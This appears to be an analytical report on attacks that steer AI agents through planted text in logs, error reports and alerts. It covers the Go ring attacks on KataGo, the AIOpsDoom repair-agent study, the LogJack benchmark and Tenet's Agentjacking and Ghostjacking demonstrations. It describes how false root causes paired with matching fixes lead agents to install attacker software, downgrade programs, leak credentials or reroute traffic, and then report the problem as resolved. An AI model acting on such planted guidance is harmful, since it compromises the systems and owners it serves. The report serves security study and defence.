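Later work on such opponents has mostly kept the aim of making the victim perform badly. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), one language model writes reward rules for the attacking agent, such as a bonus for unbalancing a sumo opponent, and another picks the rule that works best. The attacker then trains further on the moments when a mistake would hurt the victim most. It still acts only through its own moves.

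### The attacks on Go programs

The simulated robots weren't especially good at football or sumo, so their failures might have come from a lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) ran a better test in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by attacking KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, and it searches ahead before it plays. Visits measure the amount of search and are roughly the number of positions KataGo examines per move. The researchers estimated that at 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human players.

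Wang and colleagues trained adversaries by having them play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. When the researchers added a rule that prevented early passing, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

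So they trained another adversary against the patched program. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. A Go player loses a group of stones when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. KataGo badly misjudged whether the ring was in danger. For most of the game it typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

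The ring attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% at ten million. Searching ten million visits takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The adversary loses to human amateurs, but one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from its games. Without computer help, the researcher used the attack to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. It worked even when the bot had a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used it against several other top programs.

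These results are good evidence that great skill at a task doesn't make an agent hard to exploit. They are weaker evidence about planted data, because KataGo saw every stone correctly and the attacker's only goal was to win. But KataGo was following its own objective when it played into the trap, and it estimated that its position was good.

### Attempts to train the weakness away

One defence is to attack the agent during training so that it learns to cope, but early versions did poorly. Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that adding attacked observations to the training data tended to make training unstable or give little protection against strong attacks. An earlier attempt on Pong had raised the score under attack from −21 to −5, on a scale from −21 to +21.

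They proved that an adversary can do only limited damage if the agent's action probabilities change little between the true state and any permitted false one, and they trained agents to keep that change small. This clearly improved robustness in their tests. The method suits GPS readings, because a small error in position shouldn't change the route much. It is harder to apply to a repair agent, which would be useless if it hardly reacted to its log, since a single line can rightly change the whole diagnosis.

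In their 2021 study, Zhang and colleagues trained the agent and a learned adversary in turns, and found that agents with a memory of past observations could be more robust. Bai and colleagues adapted this method to their own attack, with uneven results. On the door-locking task, their version earned an average reward of 668 under three attacks, against 497 and 545 for two older methods. On a tap-opening task it earned 465, no better than the older methods, although a second version of their defence reached 1,541. These total rewards don't directly measure how often the attacker still gets the chosen behaviour.

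Gleave and colleagues trained a victim further against the opponent that had beaten it. The victim learned to resist that opponent, but when they repeated the attack, they found a new opponent that could beat it. The new opponent won by physically interfering with the victim, so the further training may at least have protected the victim against the first opponent's method.

The most thorough test has been in Go. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version using only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

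In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. The first defence was nine rounds of training, in each of which an adversary learned a new attack and KataGo learned to resist it. The second was a different type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a program that uses a vision transformer instead, and it reached about the level of top human players.

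New adversaries beat all of them:

| Program attacked | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from a separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
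| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones in a position where it would have to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network even receives a signal marking the moves the rule forbids.

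The other attacks were all variations on the ring. People find them similar and about equally easy to defend against, but a program that had learned to handle one was still vulnerable to the next. The vision transformer also lost, so convolutional networks are unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program learns by playing against copies of itself that share its blind spots.

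The defences partly worked. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the attacks it had trained against, so anyone who tested it only against those attacks would have thought it was nearly safe. But the separate adversary in the table won 81% of games at the lower search setting, after training with less than 5% of the compute used to train KataGo. It hardly ever won once KataGo searched more deeply.

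Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might still produce a robust Go program. But finding the attacks is difficult, and in the nine-round experiment it took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them.

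## What happened when it was tried on agents that repair computer systems?

In the reinforcement learning experiments, the attackers who could choose an agent's behaviour were able to rewrite its observations directly, while those with only ordinary access mostly just made the agent fail. Pasquini and colleagues tested whether an attacker with ordinary access could also choose the agent's behaviour, as the stranger at the shop needed to do. Their attacker could only use a public website, and an attack counted as successful only if the repair agent proposed the particular harmful repair the attacker had chosen. The attacks succeeded in 162 of 180 trials, or 90%.

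The first version of the study, from August 2025, had 120 trials on two test applications and a success rate of 89.2%. The later USENIX Security version added a third application and 60 more trials. *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, a summary by Koetzle and Pasquini for the RSA Conference website, still gives the older figure.

### How a repair agent handles an incident

The industry calls this kind of work AIOps, short for AI for IT operations. In a 2025 CyberWire podcast interview, *Attack of the automated ops*, Pasquini dates the term to 2016, when it mainly meant using machine learning to spot anomalies. Today it usually means language-model agents that support or replace the engineers on call.

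An alert normally starts the agent. Monitoring software raises an alert when a measurement, such as the number of failed page requests per minute, crosses a limit, or when an anomaly detector finds something unusual. A person can also start the agent by filing a ticket or sending it a chat message. Some agents instead run on a schedule and look for problems.

The agent then reads telemetry over several rounds, starting with whatever the alert mentions. It can also run commands on the machines, for example to check firewall rules. Once it is confident enough, it submits a root cause (the underlying fault it blames for the symptoms) and a remediation (its proposed fix).

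A repair agent needs broad powers to be useful. Pasquini told CyberWire that these agents have administrator-level privileges and can install software or change how a network routes its traffic. That was one of the team's main reasons for studying them. An attacker who fools a repair agent may get control of the servers, rather than just the leaked information they might get from an ordinary AI assistant.

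### How strangers' words get into the records

As in the shop example, error logs contain text written by strangers because engineers need the details of failed requests. Visitors supply some of those details, such as the address of a missing page or the username in a failed login.

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a paper on agents that investigate break-ins, describes the same problem in cloud storage, where whoever requests a file supplies the name that goes into the log. It argues that cloud providers are right to record such text faithfully, but that a language model reading the log is in the same position as one reading a stranger's web page. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites the repair-agent study for a similar conclusion: "Telemetry is an observation channel that an adversary can write to."

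Security engineers already knew of log injection, an attack in which someone breaks a log's format to forge entries or hide what they did. The attack on repair agents works without breaking the format, and the log entry is accurate in the sense that a request did fail and did contain those words. Pasquini and colleagues therefore argue that enforcing a strict log format won't stop it.

An outsider can't see which requests leave a record, so the researchers wrote a program, AIOpsDoom, that finds the public parts of a site and tries them systematically. A defender can use the same program to find out which records strangers can write to.

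### A false cause and a matching fix

A planted shortcut combines a false cause with a matching fix. The false cause plausibly gives the agent a reason to follow the recommended fix, and the recommendation keeps the agent from choosing its own repair, which might not help the attacker. The researchers didn't test either part separately.

The false cause has to fit the symptoms. The attacker can produce those symptoms, because the failed requests that carry the false explanation can also set off the alert.

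Pasquini told CyberWire that the researchers first tried standard override injections, which hardly ever worked, and then borrowed the idea of a shortcut from reward hacking. All their experiments aimed to make the system less secure, but in the extended version of the paper, Pasquini and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also use planted text to make an agent sabotage a database or overlook a real incident.

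### One attack from start to finish

In the researchers' worked example, an agent running on GPT-4o looked after a mock social network. After an alert reported a surge of failed requests, the agent listed the available performance measurements and read those for network errors, dropped data and memory use. In its fifth step it opened the web server's log, which contained the planted text, and in its sixth it read some request traces. It then submitted the attacker's false explanation as the root cause and the attacker's fix as the remediation.

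The extended version also includes an agent's written reasoning from just before and after it read a planted shortcut. Beforehand, the agent noted that the measurements showed no clear anomaly and sensibly decided to check the log of the service that handles incoming requests. Afterwards, it wrote that the log showed the cause, that this cause fitted the alert, and that it should submit its findings next.

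The agent took the match between the story and the alert as confirmation, but the attacker had produced both, so they weren't independent evidence. An engineer might have asked why a server log contained repair advice, or tested for the supposed fault before recommending anything.

In the worked example, the agent also found the exact version of the web server and included it in the diagnosis, although the attacker hadn't supplied it. Pasquini and colleagues often saw agents add facts in this way. In another of their examples, the agent linked the false cause to a recent restart of the web server. There probably had been a restart, because the researchers set the application up afresh before each run, but it didn't cause the errors.

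These additions make the attack harder to catch. An engineer who checks the version number will find it correct, and may then trust the rest of the diagnosis more. Pasquini and colleagues expect the same of automated reviewers. They didn't show any of the reports to engineers, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### The design of the experiment

The researchers tested the agents on AIOpsLab, a Microsoft benchmark that sets up realistic applications for agents to diagnose and repair. They used all three of its applications: SocialNet, a social network with more than twenty small services; AstronomyShop, an online shop with more than a dozen; and HotelReservation, a booking site.

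The tests used two frameworks, or kinds of scaffolding, called ReAct and Flash. ReAct has the model alternate between reasoning and acting. Flash, the supervised design, can also learn from past failures. Both gave the agent the same tools for reading telemetry, running commands and submitting a solution. Each ran on both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

The attacker wanted one of three repairs:

- adding a software source that the attacker controls, which lets the attacker run any code on the system
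- going back to an older version of a program with known security holes
- weakening a security setting, for example by running health checks over an unencrypted connection

The researchers tested 36 combinations of application, framework, model and harmful repair, running each five times on new virtual machines. The applications had no faults. An alert went off when more than 100 requests failed within a minute, and the attacker's requests were enough to trigger it. If the agent hadn't submitted anything after 35 rounds, the attack counted as a failure.

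Another model, o4-mini, judged whether the agent's remediation matched the one the attacker wanted. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes. A check that small could easily miss an error rate of a few percent, and even a 14% error rate would produce no mistakes in 20 verdicts about one time in twenty. But the comparison is simple, and a few wrong verdicts wouldn't change the overall result much.

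### The results

The application made the most difference to the success rate:

| Application | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialNet | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 97% |
| AstronomyShop | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 92% |
| HotelReservation | 28 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 82% |
| All three | 96% | 84% | 90% |

Pasquini and colleagues conclude that more advanced models are safer, and suggest that this is because they are more likely to notice that the planted entries look broken. The overall gap of 12 points supports their conclusion, but most of it comes from the hotel application. On the other two applications, the attacks succeeded almost as often against GPT-4.1 (55 times out of 60) as against GPT-4o (58 out of 60).

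GPT-4.1 also spent longer on the hotel incidents, averaging 16 to 29 rounds depending on the framework and the harmful repair, compared with 11 to 13 for GPT-4o. The extra work may have exposed some of the false stories, but GPT-4.1 still recommended the attacker's repair in 70% of the hotel trials.

Flash's extra supervision did very little to stop the attacks, which succeeded in 89% of trials against Flash and 91% against ReAct. The type of harmful repair didn't matter much either. Downgrades worked in 56 of 60 trials (93%), and each of the other two repairs worked in 53 of 60 (88%). That gap could easily be chance, though the researchers may be right in suggesting that a downgrade looks most like an ordinary repair.

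### Why some attacks failed

The researchers reviewed the failed runs with full access to the systems and sorted the failures into three types. In some, the planted text never reached the agent. In others, the agent read it but ignored it or followed it only in part. In the rest, the agent recognised an attack.

| Application | Text never reached the agent | Ignored, wholly or partly | Recognised as an attack |
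|---|---|---|---|
| SocialNet | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AstronomyShop | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| HotelReservation | 4 | 6 | 3 |

The failures in the hotel row add up to 13, but a success rate of 82% in 60 trials leaves only 11. The hotel and SocialNet applications had 13 failures between them, so the researchers may have counted the two SocialNet failures twice. The discrepancy is too small to affect the main findings.

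Agents recognised the attack in only 4 of these 20 failures. In 9 others, the attacker's text never reached the agent. Without those 9 runs, the attack's success rate rises to about 95%, so getting the text to the agent was harder than persuading it.

The obstacles differed between applications. In HotelReservation, strangers can write only in the request traces, which store only the web address of each request. Web addresses replace spaces and many punctuation marks with codes, so the planted text arrived garbled, and the agents often ignored it. AstronomyShop produces a lot of telemetry that strangers can't influence, so an agent could finish its investigation without opening an entry that contained the planted text.

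The researchers also counted the entries that contained their text. Per 100 requests, they found about 75 in SocialNet, 22 in HotelReservation and 5.5 in AstronomyShop. The attack worked better against AstronomyShop than against HotelReservation, which suggests that a few readable entries help an attacker more than many garbled ones.

Pasquini and colleagues add that 82% is still a high rate, since an attacker can keep trying and has to succeed only once. This is a fair point about attempts that don't reach the agent or that it ignores. An attempt that the agent recognises is worse for the attacker, because the owner will learn of it from the agent's report.

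### The comparison with override injections

The researchers also tested whether these agents would follow any instruction placed in their logs, which could explain the 90% success rate. They kept the same way of getting text into the records and the same kind of harmful repair, but replaced the false cause with ten standard override injections collected from public sources. Some were commands to ignore the model's instructions, and others used tricks such as role-play, fiction or a claim to be the system's developer. The researchers tried each injection three times on SocialNet, with a ReAct agent running on GPT-4o, and turned off the model's external safeguards so that they wouldn't block the text first.

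None of the override injections worked. The agent called the data malicious in 53.6% of runs, ignored the injected text in 42.9% and ran out of rounds in 3.6%. These shares match 15, 12 and 1 out of 28 runs, though the design should have produced 30. The attack with planted shortcuts had succeeded in all 15 trials of the same set-up.

When the agent recognised an override injection, it usually blamed a bot or an attacker and proposed countermeasures. In one case it recommended limiting requests from suspicious addresses and reviewing the firewall rules. The agent was right to blame an attacker, because the application was healthy and the attacker's requests had caused the errors. So the agent could work out what had happened, but it always failed to when the log contained a more ordinary explanation.

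Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this large. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 10% for no successes in 28 runs, and the 95% lower limit is about 82% for 15 successes in 15.

The cause of the gap is less clear, because the override injections both had a suspicious opening and lacked a false cause. The researchers didn't test a harmful repair with neither a suspicious opening nor a false cause. The agent may have believed the planted shortcuts because of the false cause, or mainly because nothing in them looked like an attack. Probably both contributed. In the 12 runs where the agent ignored the override text, it didn't flag that text as malicious, so a lack of alarming words doesn't seem to be enough by itself.

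The August 2025 version also argued that override injections fail because telemetry is so long and complicated that it dilutes them. But the planted shortcuts went into the same telemetry and succeeded every time, so dilution can't explain the difference. The conference version drops this explanation and attributes the failures to the models' training to resist standard injections.

The comparison was also a little unfair to the override injections. All ten were generic, and several had nothing to do with computer operations, whereas the researchers developed the planted shortcuts for repair agents after seeing standard injections fail. A skilled attacker could probably write a better override injection. The result shows that a tailored false diagnosis is far more effective than a generic command, at least against one agent.

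The researchers chose that set-up because it was the easiest for the attacker, which makes the complete failure of the override injections more impressive. But the gap between the planted shortcuts' 100% success rate and the injections' zero would probably be narrower in other set-ups. Against Flash and GPT-4.1 on HotelReservation, for example, planted shortcuts succeeded in only 9 of 15 trials.

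### Other alerts, and no alert

In the main experiment, an alert about failed requests directed the agent towards the errors the attacker had caused. The researchers then removed the alert and had the agent look for anomalies on its own. They used Flash with GPT-4.1, the combination that had resisted the attack best. The attack succeeded in 4 of 5 runs each on SocialNet and AstronomyShop, and in 3 of 5 on HotelReservation.

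The paper is inconsistent about which repair the attacker wanted in these runs. The text refers to a downgrade, but the results table lists the attacker's software source. If the table is right, the results for SocialNet and HotelReservation are the same as those with an alert. Fifteen runs are too few for a precise comparison, but the attack clearly doesn't depend on an alert. It still needs symptoms for the agent to find, which in these runs were the attacker's failed requests.

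The extended version also reports ten runs on SocialNet in which the alert was about failed logins. The researchers wrote new false causes to match the alert. The attacks again targeted Flash and GPT-4.1, and all ten succeeded. An attacker who can choose the symptoms can evidently write false causes to fit them.

### How much damage a success would do

An attack counted as a success in this study if the agent submitted the attacker's repair. In a fully automatic system, that could lead directly to a break-in. If an engineer has to approve each repair, the attack must also get past the engineer, and no engineers took part in the experiments. The 90% is therefore a rate of bad recommendations, and the rate of break-ins would depend on how carefully people or other software checked the recommendations.

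Some of the recommendations also gave a careful engineer a chance to avoid the harm. In one published example, the agent suggested either switching to unencrypted checks, as the attacker wanted, or setting up the encrypted connection properly. Another agent recommended the attacker's software source but advised testing the change on a separate copy of the system first. An engineer who ran that test might notice the problem, or might see the program run normally and install it everywhere.

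The three repairs also differ in how harmful they are. Software from the attacker's source could take over the system at once. An old version with a known vulnerability gives the attacker something to exploit later. Unencrypted health checks make eavesdropping easier, but an outsider would usually need some other access to benefit. The overall success rate counts all three equally, but the rate for the most dangerous one is almost the same, at 88%.

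### Healthy applications and weak agents

None of the applications in the attack trials had a real fault. During a real incident, the telemetry would also contain evidence of the true cause, and the agent might act on that instead of the planted evidence. This leaves a serious gap in the study's evidence about attackers who wait for something to break. The gap matters less for an attacker who sets off the alert, because the study tested healthy systems full of suspicious errors.

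One of the agents, Flash with GPT-4.1, also often failed when it wasn't being attacked. As part of their work on defences, Pasquini and colleagues gave it twelve ordinary repair tasks, three times each, and it succeeded in 18 of the 36 runs. The tasks were of four kinds, with nine runs of each. The agent succeeded in 8 runs at noticing that something was wrong, 6 at finding where the fault was, 4 at repairing the fault and none at analysing its cause.

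The attacks may have succeeded so often partly because the agents were poor at diagnosis, as well as because they trusted the log too much. An agent that can't work out causes for itself has little to check a planted explanation against. A better one could test the explanation against other evidence and reject it. But skill alone might not be enough, since the KataGo attacks worked on a program that played Go far better than any person.

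The study also provides little evidence about how this changes as models improve, because it compared two old models from one company, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) found that more recent models differ widely in how often they carry out repairs planted in logs.

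## Does it work on newer models and on products in use?

Researchers have since used false log entries and error reports to steer newer models and commercial coding agents, with success rates from zero to about 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command in an April 2026 benchmark, but it made the attacker's change about nine times out of ten in a demonstration that August.

### The LogJack benchmark

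Shah tested eight models on the April benchmark, LogJack, which consists of 42 log entries and similar records that Shah set up on Amazon's cloud service. Of these, 32 contain an attack and 10 are harmless controls. Six of the attacks are meant to run the attacker's own code, and the rest are meant to gain access rights, copy data out, change settings or create new resources. As in the study of repair agents, the attacker needs no special access.

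Shah wrote the attacks in three styles. Some are openly hostile, some look like routine repair guidance, and some partly conceal the command.

The agents could read the records and issue commands, but the test software intercepted every command before it could do any damage. A trial ended at the first dangerous command, or after eight turns if there wasn't one. The software recognised dangerous commands, such as changes to access rights, by matching text patterns.

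Shah also gave the agents three different sets of instructions:

- the active prompt said that the agent could run commands to investigate and fix problems
- the passive prompt added an order to report its findings and not carry out any fixes
- the encouraged prompt told the agent to carry out any fix it identified

With five trials per item, each model went through 160 attack trials and 50 control trials under each prompt. These are the results for the active prompt:

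| Model | Ran the planted command exactly | Issued any dangerous command | Issued one on harmless items | Flagged the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 9% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 21% |
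| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 72% |

The first column is Shah's main measure. It counts a trial only if the agent's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word.

Six of the eight models tried to run the attacker's own code at least once. Llama and Gemini did so in 29 of 30 trials each, and GPT-4o in 22. Neither Claude model did so under any of the three prompts.

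### Hostile and helpful wording

GPT-4o resisted an openly hostile application-log item in all five trials but obeyed one disguised as routine repair guidance in all five. This contrast is the finding closest to adversarial reward hacking. If the wording made no difference, a difference this large would occur less than 1% of the time. Pasquini and colleagues had found the same pattern in GPT-4o when they compared override injections with planted shortcuts. Microsoft's commercial filter also caught only the openly hostile item.

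It is still only one pair of items, and they may differ in more than tone. Shah says models that detected the obvious attacks consistently failed on the disguised ones, but doesn't give success rates for each style. The pattern can't hold for every model, because Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command in any style.

Two other models showed how an agent can justify a planted repair to itself. On one item, Devstral treated the log as an authority on what to do, stating that "The resolution is documented in the logs", and ran the command in all five trials.

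Gemini 2.5 Pro identified one planted command as suspicious because it would send data to an outside address, the most obvious sign of an attack. It removed the address and ran the rest without checking whether the repair was needed. This changed a setting on a production system.

### Deceived, or just obedient?

A high score in LogJack could mean that false repair guidance deceived the agent, or that the agent runs nearly any command it finds in a log. The harmless items help distinguish these explanations. Some are reports of incidents that engineers have already resolved, with the steps they took. If an agent repeats those steps, it is running commands just because they appear in a log, which is dangerous even without an attacker.

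Llama issued a dangerous command on 44% of the harmless trials, so its 86.2% partly reflects a tendency to run any command suggested in a log. GPT-4o and Gemini issued one on only 2%, so nearly all of the effect in those models must come from the attacks.

Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands slightly more often on harmless items (18%) than on attack items (15.6%), so the 15.6% rate is not evidence that the attacks influenced it. The 14 trials in which it ran the exact planted command are better evidence.

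The passive prompt tells the model not to carry out fixes. With this prompt, no model issued a dangerous command on any harmless item, but Llama still followed the log and ran the planted command in 30% of attack trials. Gemini's rate fell to 1.9%, Opus 4.6 and Qwen each ran a planted command once in 160 trials, and the other four models ran none.

That is encouraging for an owner who wants a report-only agent, but Shah counted commands, not recommendations. An agent that obeys the passive prompt can still read a false diagnosis and recommend the attacker's repair to an engineer, which the study of repair agents counted as a successful attack.

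The encouraged prompt, which instructs the model to act more freely, had mixed effects. GPT-4o tried to run the attacker's code in 28 of 30 trials, up from 22. Llama tried in 19, down from 29, and its rate on harmless items also fell by about a third. Shah doesn't explain why the prompt would make Llama more cautious.

### Why zero is not immunity

Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 31 of 160 attack trials. Shah says the model came up with these itself, under the influence of the planted text. The model issued none in 50 trials on harmless items, which supports that reading, though the attack items may also have described problems that called for more drastic repairs.

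The 19.4% isn't an attack success rate either. The text patterns flag any change to access rights, for example, even one a good engineer might make. Shah hadn't validated the patterns and calls them brittle.

But the zero may be an undercount. Each of the 31 trials ended at the first dangerous command, so nobody knows whether Sonnet would have gone on to run the planted one.

Sonnet's true rate could also be higher than the 2.3% upper limit Shah gives. That limit treats all 160 trials as independent, but the five trials of each item tend to come out alike, as they did with GPT-4o. If each item counted only once, the upper limit would be about 11%.

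The 32 attacks were fixed texts that one person wrote by hand. A real attacker who failed could rewrite the text and try again. Shah didn't test any commercial product, and says agents in real use may have narrower tools than those in LogJack.

### False error reports in Sentry

Tenet Security, an Israeli start-up, tested commercial products and in June 2026 announced an attack it calls Agentjacking. The attack goes through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (Tenet Security, 2026) explains that the key for submitting reports is public by design, because it is in the code that every visitor's browser downloads. A stranger can therefore file a false report that contains a supposed fix. When a developer asks a coding agent to deal with outstanding errors, the agent reads the report, mistakes the fix for Sentry's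 own guidance and runs the attacker's code with the developer's permissions.

This is very close to the shop example. The coding agent also acts at once, so no engineer has to approve a proposal.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that Tenet tried the attack on more than 100 organisations and succeeded 85% of the time. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, agents at more than 100 organisations ran Tenet's test code, including agents at a technology company worth about $250 billion. The agents included Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. If both accounts are right, either Tenet tested about 118 organisations or more, or the 85% is a share of error reports rather than organisations.

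Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with exposed keys that would let a stranger file a false report. An organisation is at risk only if it also has an agent that reads those reports and can run code, so an attacker could expect fewer than 2,388 victims.

The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that the agents ran the attacker's code even when instructed to ignore it. The blog of Pinggy, a software company, says that most of the failed attacks involved agents that asked for confirmation before running an unfamiliar package. If so, the confirmation step largely explains why 15% of the attacks failed, and those agents may have believed the false report as firmly as the agents that ran the code.

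Tenet told Sentry about the problem on June 3. Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the underlying weakness, which it called "technically not defensible". Instead, it added a filter that blocks one string from Tenet's demonstration, which an attacker would avoid by using different text. Sentry's position still has some merit. Genuine error reports often contain code, as Pinggy notes, so Sentry can't easily tell which ones are false. It also doesn't control what a customer's coding agent has permission to do.

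Tenet sells protection against attacks like this, so it gains when companies worry about their agents. OECD's *Tenet Security Launches to Prevent Malicious AI Agent Actions in Enterprises* (2026) describes a $6 million funding round, in the same month as the Sentry announcement, for a product that predicts and blocks harmful agent actions. This commercial interest is a good reason to read Tenet's large numbers carefully, but Sentry's reply confirms that the weakness is real.

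### Poisoned logs and alerts

On August 9, 2026, Tenet presented a follow-up called Ghostjacking at DEF CON, a hacking conference. It extended the attack to Cloudflare, which protects websites and carries their traffic, and to Datadog, which monitors computer systems.

In the Cloudflare scenario, the firewall correctly blocks a malicious request and records it word for word, including text that the attacker put there. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes an analyst then asking an agent to review the blocked requests. The agent mistakes the attacker's text for a genuine finding and changes the organisation's settings to send its web traffic to the attacker. It then reports the problem as resolved.

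SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* gives a 90% success rate for this scenario against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. In Tenet's demonstration with another product, Cursor, the agent had permission to read the firewall's records and change the site's settings. Without permission to change the settings, it could only have given bad advice.

Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially vulnerable Cloudflare set-up, including six in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* opens with the claim that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable. That figure seems to come from market share, since 42% of those companies use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog, but using either one doesn't by itself make a company vulnerable.

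The Datadog scenario relied on keys that companies had left public. Tenet found more than 2,700 of them. An attacker could use one to plant a false alert. When an engineer asked Claude Code to look for errors, it ran the attacker's code and leaked secrets, including cloud credentials. Claude Code was again running Sonnet 4.6, which had never tried to run an attacker's code in LogJack.

A new version of the Sentry attack involved two agents. Sentry's own agent, Seer, read the false report and presented the attacker's fix as its own conclusion. Cursor then received the fix from Seer and acted on it. An agent that judges evidence by its source would miss this attack, because the fix appears to come from a trusted agent. Cursor would have needed information about where Seer got the fix to detect the attack.

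Tenet reported the three attacks to the vendors in June. Before the talk, it said the vendors had fixed what they could and acknowledged that they can't fix the underlying weakness at their end. Tenet had also found a separate flaw in Claude Desktop that let an attacker get data out of a protected environment, and Anthropic fixed it.

### Why the rates differ so much

The gap between Sonnet 4.6's 0% in LogJack and its 90% in the Cloudflare scenario is too large to be due to chance. Even if the 90% comes from only ten trials, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to almost 100%. But the tests differed in several ways, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the gap.

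The attacker's text probably explains a large part of the difference in success rates. Shah averaged over 32 fixed attacks, some deliberately crude, and didn't adapt them to any model. Tenet was looking for attacks that worked. In one controlled test, it had an AI agent use each refusal from the target to revise the attack until it succeeded. A carefully chosen attack will naturally succeed more often than the average attack in a mixed collection.

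The agent's tools and permissions also matter. LogJack's agent had general-purpose tools and a few sentences of instructions. Claude Code is a finished product, and in the Cloudflare scenario the harmful action was changing a setting with a tool meant for that purpose. This may look more like routine work than running a command that downloads and runs a stranger's program.

LogJack and Tenet also measured success differently. LogJack's main measure counts only exact copies of the planted command, so an agent that reached the attacker's goal in its own words would score zero. Tenet counted whether the attack achieved its purpose. This kind of difference also helps explain why GPT-4o recommended the attacker's repair in 96% of trials in the study of repair agents but ran the planted command in only 52.5% of trials in LogJack.

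Other tests confirm that attacks on one model can succeed at very different rates in different settings. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's own results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on a single attempt and 78.6% succeeded within 200 attempts. With the extra safeguards, 57.1% succeeded within 200 attempts.

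Those numbers also show that repeated attempts help an attacker, but less than they would if each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success. In that case, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 78.6%. Some scenarios must have been easy to attack and others nearly impossible.

The channel that carries the planted text can make just as much difference. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a leaderboard from May 2026, gives Opus 4.6 the lowest overall attack success rate of five models, at 10.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest, at 29.6%. But in Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)*, attacks succeeded every time against all five models when the planted text arrived in a group chat. That test had only 15 cases, but the 10.7% overall rate is still a poor guide to the risk for an agent that reads group chats.

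### The latest models

Developers have made clear progress on prompt injection in general. Digital Applied (2026) cites Anthropic's safety report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June 2026. In that report, attacks that adapted to the model's responses succeeded 0.41% of the time in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. In its report on Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes the model as an improvement on its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, especially in resisting injection.

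OpenAI's recent models are much better at resisting attacks typed directly to them than attacks that arrive in outside content. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German consultancy ctsd, reports that GPT-6 Astra repelled 99.99% of direct attacks but failed in 8.5% of indirect ones, compared with 4.8% for Claude Opus 5. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol also repelled 99.99% of direct attacks but failed in nearly 3% of indirect ones.

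Only the indirect figures are relevant to adversarial reward hacking, because the attacker never talks to the agent. Even those figures average over a mixture of attacks. ctsd's examples are PDFs, email attachments, web pages and database entries. The average could be low even if the rate for false diagnoses in logs is high, as happened with group chats.

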